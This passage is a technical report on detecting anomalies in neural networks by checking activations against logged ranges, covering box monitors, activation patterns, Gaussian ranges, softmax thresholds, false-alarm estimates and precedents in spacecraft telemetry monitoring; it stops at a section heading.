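# Detecting anomalies in neural networks with ranges of logged activations, and the failures this misses

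## What a range check on a neural network is

A range check on a neural network compares the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those logged at the same places in the past. It raises an alarm when an activation is lower or higher than any on record for its place. The network is usually already trained and in use, for instance to recognise traffic signs, and the check runs beside it. Engineers want such a check because the network itself gives no sign when something has gone wrong. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) starts from the fact that a classifier must output one of the classes it learned, whatever the input. A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence.

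### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which the next layer takes as its input. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, writes the network as a chain of functions, $g^n(\dots g^2(g^1(x)))$, where $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say) and $n$ is the number of layers.

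Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, which many papers call a neuron. In the simplest kind of layer, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight set in training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if the incoming numbers are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the constant is zero, the sum is 0.4 and a unit with a ReLU outputs 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the output would be 0. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, so a different image will usually produce a different activation.

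Anyone who runs the network can read these numbers, since the computer calculates all of them on the way to the answer. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for building networks, the usual tool is a forward hook, a small function that the programmer attaches to a part of the network. According to the manual page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, PyTorch calls the hook every time that part has computed its output, and passes the hook both the input and the output. The hook can record the numbers. It can also return a changed output, which replaces the original for the rest of the calculation. This allows clamping, which replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit.

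Checking the range of each pixel in an input image hardly works. Over a few thousand photographs, almost every pixel will have been very dark at some point and very bright at another, so the ranges would exclude almost nothing. Cheng therefore monitors units in layers close to the output, whose values represent high-level features of the image. The hope is that an unfamiliar object produces unfamiliar feature values even though each of its pixels is ordinary.

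### From a log to an alarm

For example, a network might handle five inputs correctly, with one of its units producing activations of 0.9, 1.4, 0.6, 2.1 and 1.7. These values are stored in a log, and the unit's range is the interval from the lowest to the highest, 0.6 to 2.1. While the network runs, a program called the monitor compares each new activation with this range. If the unit outputs 1.2 on a sixth input, the monitor does nothing because the value is inside the range, even though 1.2 is not in the log. If the unit outputs 3.0 on a seventh input, the monitor raises an alarm because the value is above the upper limit.

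A real monitor does the same for many units at once. Each unit has its own lower limit $L_j$ and upper limit $U_j$, and in the plain version that Cheng describes, the monitor warns as soon as any activation $a_j$ satisfies $a_j < L_j$ or $a_j > U_j$. The set of activation vectors (lists holding one activation per monitored unit) in which every unit lies within its own range is called a box, for any number of units. With one unit the box is a line segment, with two a rectangle, and with three a brick shape.

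*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) puts ranges on as many as 17,664 values in an image classifier. A monitor with that many ranges stores 35,328 limits, two for each value, however many images the log covers. The comparisons take little computation because the network computes the activations anyway. *RangeAD* uses the number of values outside their ranges as a score, rather than raising an alarm at the first one, so somebody still has to decide what score should trigger an alarm.

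### Four outcomes, and two ways to score a monitor

On any input, the network either answers correctly or fails, and the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a made-up test in which the network gets 100 of 10,000 inputs wrong.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Network fails** | correct alarm: 60 | miss: 40 |
| **Network answers correctly** | false alarm: 90 | correct silence: 9,810 |

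Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 60 out of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. An operator who has to check every alarm cares about precision, while recall matters more to someone the network's mistake would hurt.

Widening every range removes false alarms but also lets more failures through. Cheng encountered both problems with monitors for a vehicle on a laboratory race track. Tiny changes in the light during the day could make a monitor warn when nothing strange had happened, and he considers even a false-alarm rate of 1% too high for autonomous driving. (At thirty camera images a second, 1% would mean a false alarm about every three seconds.) Yet some of the monitors he tried that gave no false alarms hardly ever warned of anything. In the table, 90 false alarms among 9,900 correct answers is a rate of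 0.9%, but more than half of all alarms are false because failures are so much rarer than correct answers.

### Novel inputs and corrupted numbers

Researchers have used this test for two quite different troubles.

One kind of anomaly is a novel input, also called an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the training data, such as an object of a class the network never learned. The network still computes as its designers intended, but the input is unfamiliar. Henzinger and colleagues used their box monitor to detect such inputs, and Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) still build boxes from the minimum and maximum of each monitored value in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. As Henzinger and colleagues state, the test assumes that in the layers near the output, inputs of the same class produce similar activations and inputs of different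 classes produce different ones. Where this assumption fails, a novel input can produce activations similar to those of familiar inputs, and the test can miss it.

The other problem is a corrupted number. The input is normal, but a hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, has altered a weight or an activation. When such an error changes the network's answer without a crash or an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) give the example of a driving system that classifies a person as background because of such an error. They log the network's activations on normal images and treat any later value outside the logged range as a sign of a fault. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner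 (2026) inject hardware faults into the training of language models and find that the damage ranges from short spikes in the measured error to model weights that stay wrong.

"Failure" means slightly different things in the two uses, which matters when comparing scores. Henzinger and colleagues count every wrong answer as a failure. This includes every answer to an input of an unknown class, because the correct class is not one the network can choose. Geissler and colleagues count only images that the healthy network classified correctly and the faulty network got wrong, so their recall excludes mistakes the network would have made without the fault.

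The same test can catch both an unfamiliar input, such as a picture of a lorry among pictures of cats, and a hardware fault, such as a flipped bit, because its ranges come from normal operation alone and it needs no examples of failure. This helps where failures are rare or nobody has collected examples of them. A detector that learns from labelled failures can recognise only the kinds it has been shown, and Martínez Heras and Donati (2014), in *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection*, observe that the most harmful anomalies in operating spacecraft are generally those happening for the first time. Hinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection significantly, but add that tuning a detector on known anomalies often doesn't help it detect unforeseen ones.

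The log has to be free of failures, because a failure in it can widen the range and make later occurrences of the same failure look normal. The monitor also detects differences from the log, which are not necessarily failures. Martínez Heras and Donati set out to build an automatic anomaly detector, concluded that they could not, and settled on the name "novelty detection", because a new behaviour may be a fault or a healthy behaviour missing from the log.

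Building the monitor requires no examples of failures, but measuring its recall does, so the tester has to supply them. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. Geissler and colleagues deliberately flipped bits. Each recall figure therefore covers only the kinds of failure someone thought to test, and leaves out any kind that was in neither the log nor the tests.

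### Limit checking before neural networks

Operators of machines and spacecraft checked measurements against limits long before anyone applied the idea to neural network activations. A satellite sends down measurements, called telemetry, and engineers set upper and lower limits for selected temperatures, voltages and currents. Martínez Heras and Donati describe how the practice grew more elaborate, with soft limits inside hard limits and different limits for different operating modes. A measurement that crossed a soft limit needed attention, and one that crossed a hard limit needed it more urgently. But people still had to choose the limits and keep adjusting them as the mission progressed and the equipment aged.

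NASA's Inductive Monitoring System instead learned its limits from archived data. *Inductive System Health Monitoring* (Iverson, 2004) describes software that groups similar records from normal operation and stores the lowest and highest value of every measurement in each group. In one example, a group allows a pressure between 2855.8 and 2857.6 together with a valve opening between 86.2% and 86.8%. In the strictest mode, described in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* (Iverson, 2005), new data count as normal only if all the values fall within the limits of a single group. These groups are boxes in the sense defined above, with sensor readings in place of activations.

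Iverson tested the system on data from the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its left wing during launch. He built the ranges from temperature sensors in the wings on five earlier flights, then measured how far the readings from the final launch fell from the nearest group. Shortly after the foam struck, the deviation on the left wing rose to nearly five times that on the right. Mission control first noticed a sign of damage on re-entry, seventeen days after launch. In 2005 he repeated the analysis with ten earlier flights and a different choice of sensors, and the left wing's deviation was again larger, at nearly three times the right's. The result is impressive, but he obtained it after the accident, when everyone knew which wing to look at. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson,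 Martin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the software was in regular service by 2012, monitoring the gyroscopes that steer the International Space Station, using ranges learned from seven to ten months of archived data.

Henzinger and colleagues took the boxes in the neural-network version from program analysis, a branch of computer science that bounds the values a program's variables can take, rather than directly from this earlier work. Both approaches have the same weakness because both use boxes.

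### The question of silence

In mid-May 2009, a thermostat on XMM-Newton, a European X-ray satellite, began switching at temperatures that grew closer together, until the temperature was oscillating in a narrow band. It once fell to almost 22 degrees without setting off an alarm. Flight controllers found the problem on 13 July, two months after it started, when the temperature reached 21.25 degrees and crossed the lower limit. Martínez Heras and Donati remark that anomalous readings can be further inside the limits than healthy ones, as happens when a thermostat swings too little. Even limits set at the edges of its normal swing would not have caught the narrowing.

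Brighenti, Ricatto and colleagues (2023), in *Improving satellites constellations monitoring and diagnostics with CASTeC*, report a similar case from another satellite. The satellite's flight plan froze, and one of its instruments stopped collecting data. The electrical current linked to the instrument changed pattern but stayed within its normal bounds, and the operators learned of the fault almost two days later, when the data failed to arrive. The paper promotes its authors' own monitoring software, so the example is hardly a neutral choice, but it is easy to believe.

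In these in-range failures, something goes wrong while every monitored value stays within its range. The way a box is constructed does not rule them out for a neural network. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly note that an activation vector outside the box certainly differs from every vector used to build it, while a vector inside may or may not. For a vector inside the box, the monitor shows only that each unit's value lies between the lowest and highest of its own past values.

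When the monitor raises no alarm, the chance of a failure is the share of failures among the cases with no alarm. In the table above, this is 40 out of 9,850, or about 0.4%, compared with 1% across all inputs. Precision and recall do not give this figure directly. The 0.4% applies only if the same kinds of failure occur in use as in the test, and in the same proportions. The table has no count for kinds of failure that the test did not include, so the operator needs some other reason to believe that they would push a value out of its range.

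## How ranges are built from logged values

### The minimum-maximum algorithm

A program can find every unit's lowest and highest logged activation in a single pass through the log. The method has three steps:

1. Give every unit $j$ an empty range by setting $L_j = \infty$ and $U_j = -\infty$.
2. Run the network on each logged input. For each unit's activation $a_j$, replace $L_j$ with $\min(L_j, a_j)$ and $U_j$ with $\max(U_j, a_j)$.
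3. In use, raise an alarm if any unit leaves its range.

The lower limit starts at infinity and the upper limit at minus infinity. Every number is below infinity and above minus infinity, so the first logged activation replaces both limits.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network that has two monitored units. Four training inputs of one class produce the activation vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). After the first vector, the ranges are single points, 0.30 and 0.45. The second vector widens them to 0.30–0.38 and 0.45–0.51. The third and fourth raise only the first unit's upper limit, to 0.40 and then to 0.52. The final ranges form the box [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51].

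Suppose the network receives the input (0.3, 0.65). The two units output 0.46 and 0.48, both within their ranges, so the monitor raises no alarm. For the input (0.6, 0.6), they output 0.36 and 0.54. The first value is in range, but the second is above its unit's upper limit of 0.51, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Building the box for $d$ units from $m$ logged inputs takes time proportional to $md$, and checking a new input takes time proportional to $d$. The program stores only the $2d$ limits, since it can discard each logged vector after updating them, and it can add new vectors later in the same way. Every logged input lies within the limits, so the monitor never raises an alarm on one. But the ranges can only grow, so a single outlier in the log can keep a range too wide until someone rebuilds it.

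### A box for each class and each cluster

The toy network has a second class, whose five training inputs give a box of [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. A single box around both classes would be [0, 0.52] by [0.27, 0.51], and the two separate boxes cover about a seventh of its area. The vector (0.2, 0.4), for example, is in the large box but in neither of the small ones.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore build separate boxes for each class, and the monitor checks an input only against the boxes for the class the network predicts. This way, the monitor can also catch a novel input that lands in another class's box, such as one whose activations fit the box for cats but which the network calls a dog. However, the log needs class labels, and each box is built from only a fraction of the log. The German traffic sign dataset GTSRB has so few images per class (under 1,000) that the limits had not settled,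 and Henzinger and colleagues had to make those boxes coarser.

They also leave out every logged input that the network misclassified. They don't consider this crucial, but in their experiments it reduced misses.

The vectors of one class can form separate groups, such as those for sevens written with and without a crossbar. To avoid covering the empty space between groups, Henzinger and colleagues divide each class's vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into $k$ groups around $k$ mean vectors, and put a box around each group. To choose $k$, they add groups until one more would reduce the total squared distance from the means by less than a fraction $\tau$, for instance 7%.

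Clustering takes far longer than building the boxes. On a laptop, clustering took 159 seconds for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while building the boxes took under 8. Ordinary k-means also needs all the vectors at once, so the program can no longer discard them as it goes. Henzinger and colleagues note that an online clustering algorithm would avoid this. Using too many clusters also makes the boxes too small to be useful. If a cluster contains only one vector, its box is a single point and accepts only an identical vector.

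### Measuring the empty space with resolution boxes

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, looked for a better way to choose $\tau$. They divided the overall box into equal cells, with as many cells along each side as there were logged vectors, and counted how many cells the clusters' boxes touched.

In their example, five vectors have an overall box of [0.1, 1.0] by [0.2, 1.0], divided into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Clustering splits the vectors into a group of three and a group of two. The first group's box, [0.1, 0.2] by [0.5, 1.0], touches four cells, and the second group's box, [0.6, 1.0] by [0.2, 0.3], touches three. The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. Clustering has removed more than 72% of the original box, because a cell counts in full even when a box covers only part of it. If the coverage hardly changes between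 two values of $\tau$, there is little reason to test the values between them.

Wu and colleagues also build separate boxes for misclassified inputs. The monitor accepts a vector that lies only in a box of correct classifications, reports "uncertainty" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. In one of their examples, a single box around four correctly classified vectors, [0.078, 0.79] by [0.062, 0.71], also contains two vectors that the network assigned to the same class by mistake. Clustering replaces this box with two smaller ones, one on either side of the mistakes, which removes the overlap. If the overlap persists even with small clusters, the network itself may not separate the classes well in that layer, which no choice of boxes can fix.

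One study tested monitors for every digit, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$ on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which served as novel inputs. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many novel inputs, because most of the boxes were too coarse. In most cases, lowering $\tau$ to tighten the boxes did not add false alarms until $\tau$ fell below 0.1. The best setting differed from digit to digit, which is a reason not to use one $\tau$ for the whole network.

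### Several layers and wider boxes

A monitor can also watch several layers. Henzinger and colleagues give each layer its own boxes and accept an input only if its values fall inside a box at every layer, so adding a layer can only add alarms, true or false. On MNIST, most of the added alarms were true. The last hidden layer was enough by itself when the network had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, several layers did better than any single one. Wu and colleagues found that the output layer worked best for MNIST and the fourth-to-last layer usually worked best for pictures of clothing. They know of no rule for predicting which layer will work best.

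The last refinement is to enlarge the finished boxes so that a normal input just outside the logged values does not cause an alarm. Enlarging the toy box by 10% around its centre turns the ranges into 0.289–0.531 and 0.447–0.513. The rejected vector (0.36, 0.54) is still outside, because the box would have to double in size to reach it. On MNIST with five known digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove every false alarm. They took that value from the test results, so it might not be quite enough for new images. Enlargement also admits more novel inputs, and it widens every range in proportion, even those that were already too wide.

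### A softmax threshold is a range on an output

A common and much simpler check uses only the network's final outputs. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the final scores into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. People often read these numbers as probabilities. The check rejects an input if the number for the predicted class is below a threshold $\alpha$, such as 0.9.

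Henzinger and colleagues point out that this is a box monitor too. The output for the predicted class has the range $[\alpha, 1]$, and every other output has the range $(-\infty, \infty)$, which excludes nothing. A person chooses $\alpha$, whereas the other ranges in this section come from logged values.

The check is weak because networks are often just as confident about novel inputs. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and plotted its three outputs for known and unknown clothes. For both, the network tended to give at least one class a probability of 0, and it often gave two classes 0 and the third 1. A novel garment with an output of 1 is inside the range for any $\alpha$.

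With $n$ classes, the highest of the $n$ probabilities is at least $1/n$, so a threshold of 0.9 is easier to reach with two classes than with ten. Henzinger and colleagues corrected for this by placing the threshold nine-tenths of the way from $1/n$ to 1, which is 0.95 for two classes.

### On/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each ReLU unit is on (a positive output) or off (zero), instead of storing limits. Each input produces a string of ones and zeros, and for each class the monitor stores the set of strings produced by correctly classified training images. It raises an alarm when an input's string is not in the set for the predicted class.

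To loosen the exact-match requirement, the monitor can also accept strings that differ from a stored one in a few places. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. If the stored string is 001, allowing a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 units, allowing a distance of up to 2 adds 820 strings around each stored one.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a 40-unit layer of an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. All the images were digits, so the failures here are ordinary misclassifications rather than responses to novel inputs. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from their other figures.

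| Allowed distance | Images with an alarm | Share of alarms that were mistakes | Share of mistakes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that alarms become more trustworthy as the distance grows. Precision triples, but recall falls from 69% to 16%, so at a distance of 2 the monitor misses about five out of six mistakes.

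An on/off pattern records which units were on together, which ranges do not. But it ignores size, so activations of 3 and 3 million produce the same pattern, while a range check would catch the 3 million. Patterns are also harder to store. Cheng and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets of patterns, and put the practical limit at around 200 units. For wider layers, they suggest monitoring only the units with the most influence on the predicted class.

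### Experiments with withheld classes

Henzinger and colleagues compared boxes, on/off patterns and softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 datasets. They trained each network on the first $k$ of a dataset's $n$ classes, varying $k$ from 2 upwards, and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. They built each monitor from the network's training images and tested it on images of all $n$ classes.

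The softmax threshold did badly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, even after correcting for the number of classes. Adding it to the box monitor as a second check did not clearly improve the results. On MNIST, the on/off pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images, for a single layer. The box monitor covered four layers and took 8 seconds to build, not counting the clustering, and 2 seconds to check the images. For a layer of 84 units, the pattern monitor ran out of memory on a machine with 8 GB. The box monitor took less than a millisecond per image on every dataset.

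In one variant, Henzinger and colleagues also added the known classes' test images to the log. False alarms vanished, which proves little, since a monitor cannot raise an alarm on an input it has logged. But in many runs the monitor still detected about as many novel inputs as before. In those runs, the extra images had widened the ranges enough to cover the normal test inputs but not many more of the novel ones.

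These conditions are favourable for a monitor. The network was trained on only two of the ten digits, so roughly eight in ten test images are clear examples of classes absent from its training data.

### Gaussian intervals and voting

In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of range. For each unit and class, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logged activations and used $[\mu - 2\sigma, \mu + 2\sigma]$ as the range. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them fall inside this range.

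A Gaussian range is much less sensitive to a stray value than a minimum-maximum range. Suppose a log holds 999 activations with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one activation of 10. The minimum-maximum method sets the upper limit at 10. The Gaussian method sets it at about 1.6, compared with 1.2 without the stray value.

But normal inputs now often produce activations outside the ranges. In a layer of 40 units, an average of two would be out of range on a normal input. The monitor therefore counts the units that are in range and raises an alarm only if there are too few.

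To compare the two monitors, Hashemi and colleagues set the voting threshold separately for each run so that about the same share of alarms was false for both. The Gaussian monitor then detected about as many novel inputs as the boxes or more, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. In their plots, both monitors' detection rates stay above roughly 85% on the traffic signs, but range from roughly 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on how many classes the network knew. Hashemi and colleagues call the occasional low detection rates and high false-alarm rates a problem for industrial use. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that were false (one minus the precision), so their figures are not comparable with a rate per normal input.

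Tests of single layers on MNIST support monitoring layers near the output. The Gaussian monitor detected 44.6% of novel inputs when applied to the fifth of eight layers and 73.5% when applied to the eighth. Using the last four layers together raised detection to only 80.0%, while the share of false alarms rose from 6.4% to 9.8%.

Gaussian ranges are less affected by stray values, and clustering keeps ranges from covering the gaps between groups of values. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined the two by computing Gaussian ranges for each k-means cluster. They set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified inputs caused an alarm, and tested how many of the network's errors the monitor caught. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using three clusters per class raised the share of errors caught from 5.2% to 21.7%,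 which still left almost four in five undetected. Raising alarms at random on a tenth of all inputs would catch 10% of errors, so the version without clusters did worse than chance. On the traffic signs, which are easier, clustering raised the share from 21.7% to 49.9%.

Separate ranges for each class do not suit object detectors, which can find many things in one street scene and so have no single predicted class to look up. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues returned to one Gaussian range per unit for all images. Their monitor counts the units outside their ranges and raises an alarm if at most 5% of the images in a second set of normal images, the calibration set, have a count at least as high. In an early trial with 100 images from another dataset, every image had a higher count than any calibration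 image, even though those images, too, were taken from a car driving through a German city. The monitor had evidently detected a difference between the datasets, but that difference need not harm the detector.

### Counting violations, and how boxes compare with current detectors

A plain box gives only a yes or a no, so to compare it with other detectors, researchers need a score that they can cut off at any level. They usually summarise this score with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one.

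Hinkamp and colleagues use the number of violations as their score. They compared several ways of setting the limits on twelve tabular datasets. Limits placed beyond the logged minimum and maximum gave the fewest false alarms, but their AUROC never exceeded 76%. Limits slightly inside the extremes, such as those that cut off the lowest and highest 1% of logged values, came close to 80%. Such tight limits are workable with this score because a single violation does not trigger an alarm.

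With those limits, the method had a higher average AUROC than all eighteen anomaly detectors it was compared with. But these were general-purpose methods, most of which don't use the network, rather than the specialised detectors of novel inputs that a user would consider today. The ranges did better than almost all of them even before any training, when the network's weights were still random. So on such data, the ranges partly detect that an input is numerically unusual, which requires no learned features.

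Yahiaoui and colleagues, who supply the comparison with specialised detectors, changed the box monitor in several ways. In an image network, a channel is a group of units that detect the same feature, each at a different position in the image. They set ranges for each channel rather than each position, covering the lowest activation, the highest, and the share of positions where the activation is positive, all measured before the ReLU. The score is the number of violations, meaning values outside their ranges, for the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class. A second version counts violations for every class and averages the counts, weighted by the network's probabilities. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a class with 10 violations and 0.4 to one with 50, the score is 26.

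The table gives AUROC percentages on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detectors of novel inputs. "Far" inputs, such as pictures of textures, look quite different from the training images, while "near" inputs show similar kinds of object. ImageNet refers to the 1,000-class version.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.7 | 88.0 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
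| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| SCALE | 86.4 | 84.8 | 96.5 | 81.4 |
| Boxes, predicted class only | 94.5 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 75.5 |
| Boxes, weighted over classes | 94.5 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 78.6 |

The nearest-neighbour detector stores the logged vectors and measures how far a new vector is from the closest ones. Boxes store only limits, yet match or beat it in every column. SCALE, which rescales the activations before the network computes its outputs, does better than boxes on ImageNet but clearly worse on CIFAR-10. For near inputs on two transformers, the weighted boxes scored 82.3 and 83.0, compared with 80.1 and 79.0 for the best competing methods, which did not include SCALE.

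As of 2026, boxes are still competitive at detecting novel inputs, at least in a test by this version's developers. These scores don't apply to the original monitor, which raises an alarm at the first violation. The weighting makes a large difference on ImageNet, where boxes without it do slightly worse than the plain softmax score on near inputs.

Adding ranges can also worsen the detection of near inputs. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Yahiaoui and colleagues first used ranges on only the last hidden layer, then added channels from three earlier layers. The AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0% for far inputs but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% for near inputs. They explain that early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which a photograph of an unknown animal shares with photographs of known ones.

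## How often normal inputs leave the range

Before running the monitor, an engineer can estimate how often normal inputs will cause false alarms. The estimate requires only the size of the log and the number of units, and it holds for any distribution of activations.

### The chance of a new extreme

Suppose a log holds $n$ activations of one unit, and the unit then processes one more normal input. Assume that the $n+1$ values are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, and that no two are equal. The new value is as likely as any other to be the largest, so it exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$. By the same argument, it is equally likely to fall below the old minimum. It cannot do both, so it leaves the range with probability $2/(n+1)$.

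With five logged activations, the chance that a normal input falls outside the range is 2/6, so one normal input in three would set off an alarm. With 999 logged activations, the chance is one in 500. Ties can only lower the chance, because a value equal to the logged maximum is still in range.

With $d$ units, a normal input falls outside $2d/(n+1)$ ranges on average. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it falls outside at least one, which cannot be higher than this average. The rate equals the average only if no input falls outside more than one range. Units in the same layer often respond to related features, so violations tend to occur together and the true rate is lower. For ReLU units with a lower limit of zero, a new activation can violate only the upper limit, so the bound is $d/(n+1)$.

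The bound is proportional to the number of units divided by the number of logged inputs. Keeping it below 0.01% for 40 ReLU units takes about 400,000 logged inputs, or that many per class if each class has its own box. Hinkamp and colleagues set 17,664 ranges in an image classifier. With that many ranges, a log of 50,000 inputs would still leave an average of 0.7 violations per normal input, which is a good reason to count violations instead of raising an alarm at the first one.

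### Three networks

The MNIST network that Henzinger and colleagues monitored has 40 units in its last hidden layer and about 6,000 training images per digit. With one box per digit on that layer and lower limits of zero, the false-alarm rate is at most 40/6,001, or 0.67%.

The bound is much higher for their traffic sign network. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, an average of 912 per class, and the last hidden layer has 84 units, so the bound is 84/913, or 9.2%. This helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes for this dataset by 10% after building them, but not those for the other datasets.

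Clustering raises the bound further, because each box is then built from fewer images. Splitting a class into $k$ clusters multiplies the bound by roughly $k$, although a vector just outside one cluster's box may be inside another's. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters in a class to the square root of its number of images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this gives 22 clusters of about 23 images each. A new value from such a cluster would leave its range about one time in twelve. They found that adding clusters slightly worsened the detection of near inputs on CIFAR-100, and they suspect noise in the extremes of small clusters. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class.

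A much longer log provides the best check of the formula. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) set an upper limit for each of the 13 activation layers in VGG16, an image classifier. Each limit was the highest activation that any unit in the layer produced on 186,056 training images. The formula gives $50{,}000 \times 13/186{,}057$, so layers should exceed their limits about 3.5 times in 50,000 new images. Chen and colleagues observed five cases. Five or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with the formula, though it comes from only one network.

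### Where the derivation fails

The logged activations usually come from training images, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit those images. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues classified 99% of their training images correctly but only 71–95% of the test images, depending on how many classes they were trained on. Such networks may also produce different activations for training images than for new ones, and new images would then leave the ranges more often than the formula predicts. Logging normal inputs that were not used in training avoids this problem. Henzinger and colleagues allow this but did not do it in their main experiments.

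For video, the formula gives too low a rate if $n$ is the number of images, because most images are nearly identical to the one before. At thirty images a second, a log of 100,000 images covers less than an hour of driving and contains far fewer than 100,000 independent scenes. Conditions can also change after logging ends, as the light did on Cheng's race track.

Leaving misclassified inputs out of the log does no harm here, since only correctly handled inputs can cause false alarms.

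Even when exchangeability holds, $1/(n+1)$ is an average over all possible logs. A particular log may happen to contain no high values. For about one log in twenty, the chance that a new normal input exceeds a unit's upper limit is more than three times the average.

### Limits that allow for small changes in the input

In his race track experiment, Cheng reduced false alarms by widening the ranges. For each training input, his program calculates the interval in which each monitored activation could fall if every pixel changed by up to a small amount $\Delta$. It then builds the ranges from these intervals instead of from single activations.

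The unit from the start of this report shows how the calculation works. It has weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and for incoming values of 2 and 3 it outputs 0.4. If each incoming value can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible output is $0.5 \times 1.9 - 0.2 \times 3.1 = 0.33$ and the highest is $0.5 \times 2.1 - 0.2 \times 2.9 = 0.47$. The program passes the interval from 0.33 to 0.47 on to the next layer and repeats the calculation there. At the monitored layer, every training input $v$ has an interval $[l_j(v), u_j(v)]$ for each unit $j$, and the limits are

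$$L_j = \min_v l_j(v), \qquad U_j = \max_v u_j(v).$$

This guarantees that the monitor won't raise an alarm if a new input differs from some training input by at most $\Delta$ at every pixel. The intervals are often wider than necessary because the calculation assumes that every incoming value takes its worst case at the same time, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Cheng names tighter methods but used plain intervals. The calculation can also start at a later layer, and $\Delta$ then limits changes in that layer's activations instead of in the pixels.

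Cheng tested this with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for the vehicle. His best ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. It raised alarms at a substantially higher rate in the dark, at a construction site and with ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. With the perturbation-robust limits, false alarms fell to 0.125%, and Cheng describes the detection rate as roughly unchanged. He calls the evaluation preliminary and does not say whether these figures come from ranges or from on/off patterns, which the method can also use.

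The guarantee covers few of the images that a moving camera takes, because many pixels change by far more than a small $\Delta$ when the vehicle moves half a metre. The fall in false alarms is therefore an experimental result, and it might be different on another track. The guarantee also means that if someone changes a training image by less than $\Delta$ per pixel and the network now gets it wrong, the monitor will always miss the failure.

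Whether 0.125% is a good rate depends on how often the network runs. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car has to process an image every 33 milliseconds, or about thirty a second. At that speed, a rate of 0.62% means a false alarm about every 5 seconds, and 0.125% means one about every 27 seconds. One false alarm an hour would require a rate of 1 in 108,000. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector with a target rate of 0.1%, which means a false alarm only about every three hours because its data arrive every ten seconds.

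### When failures are rare

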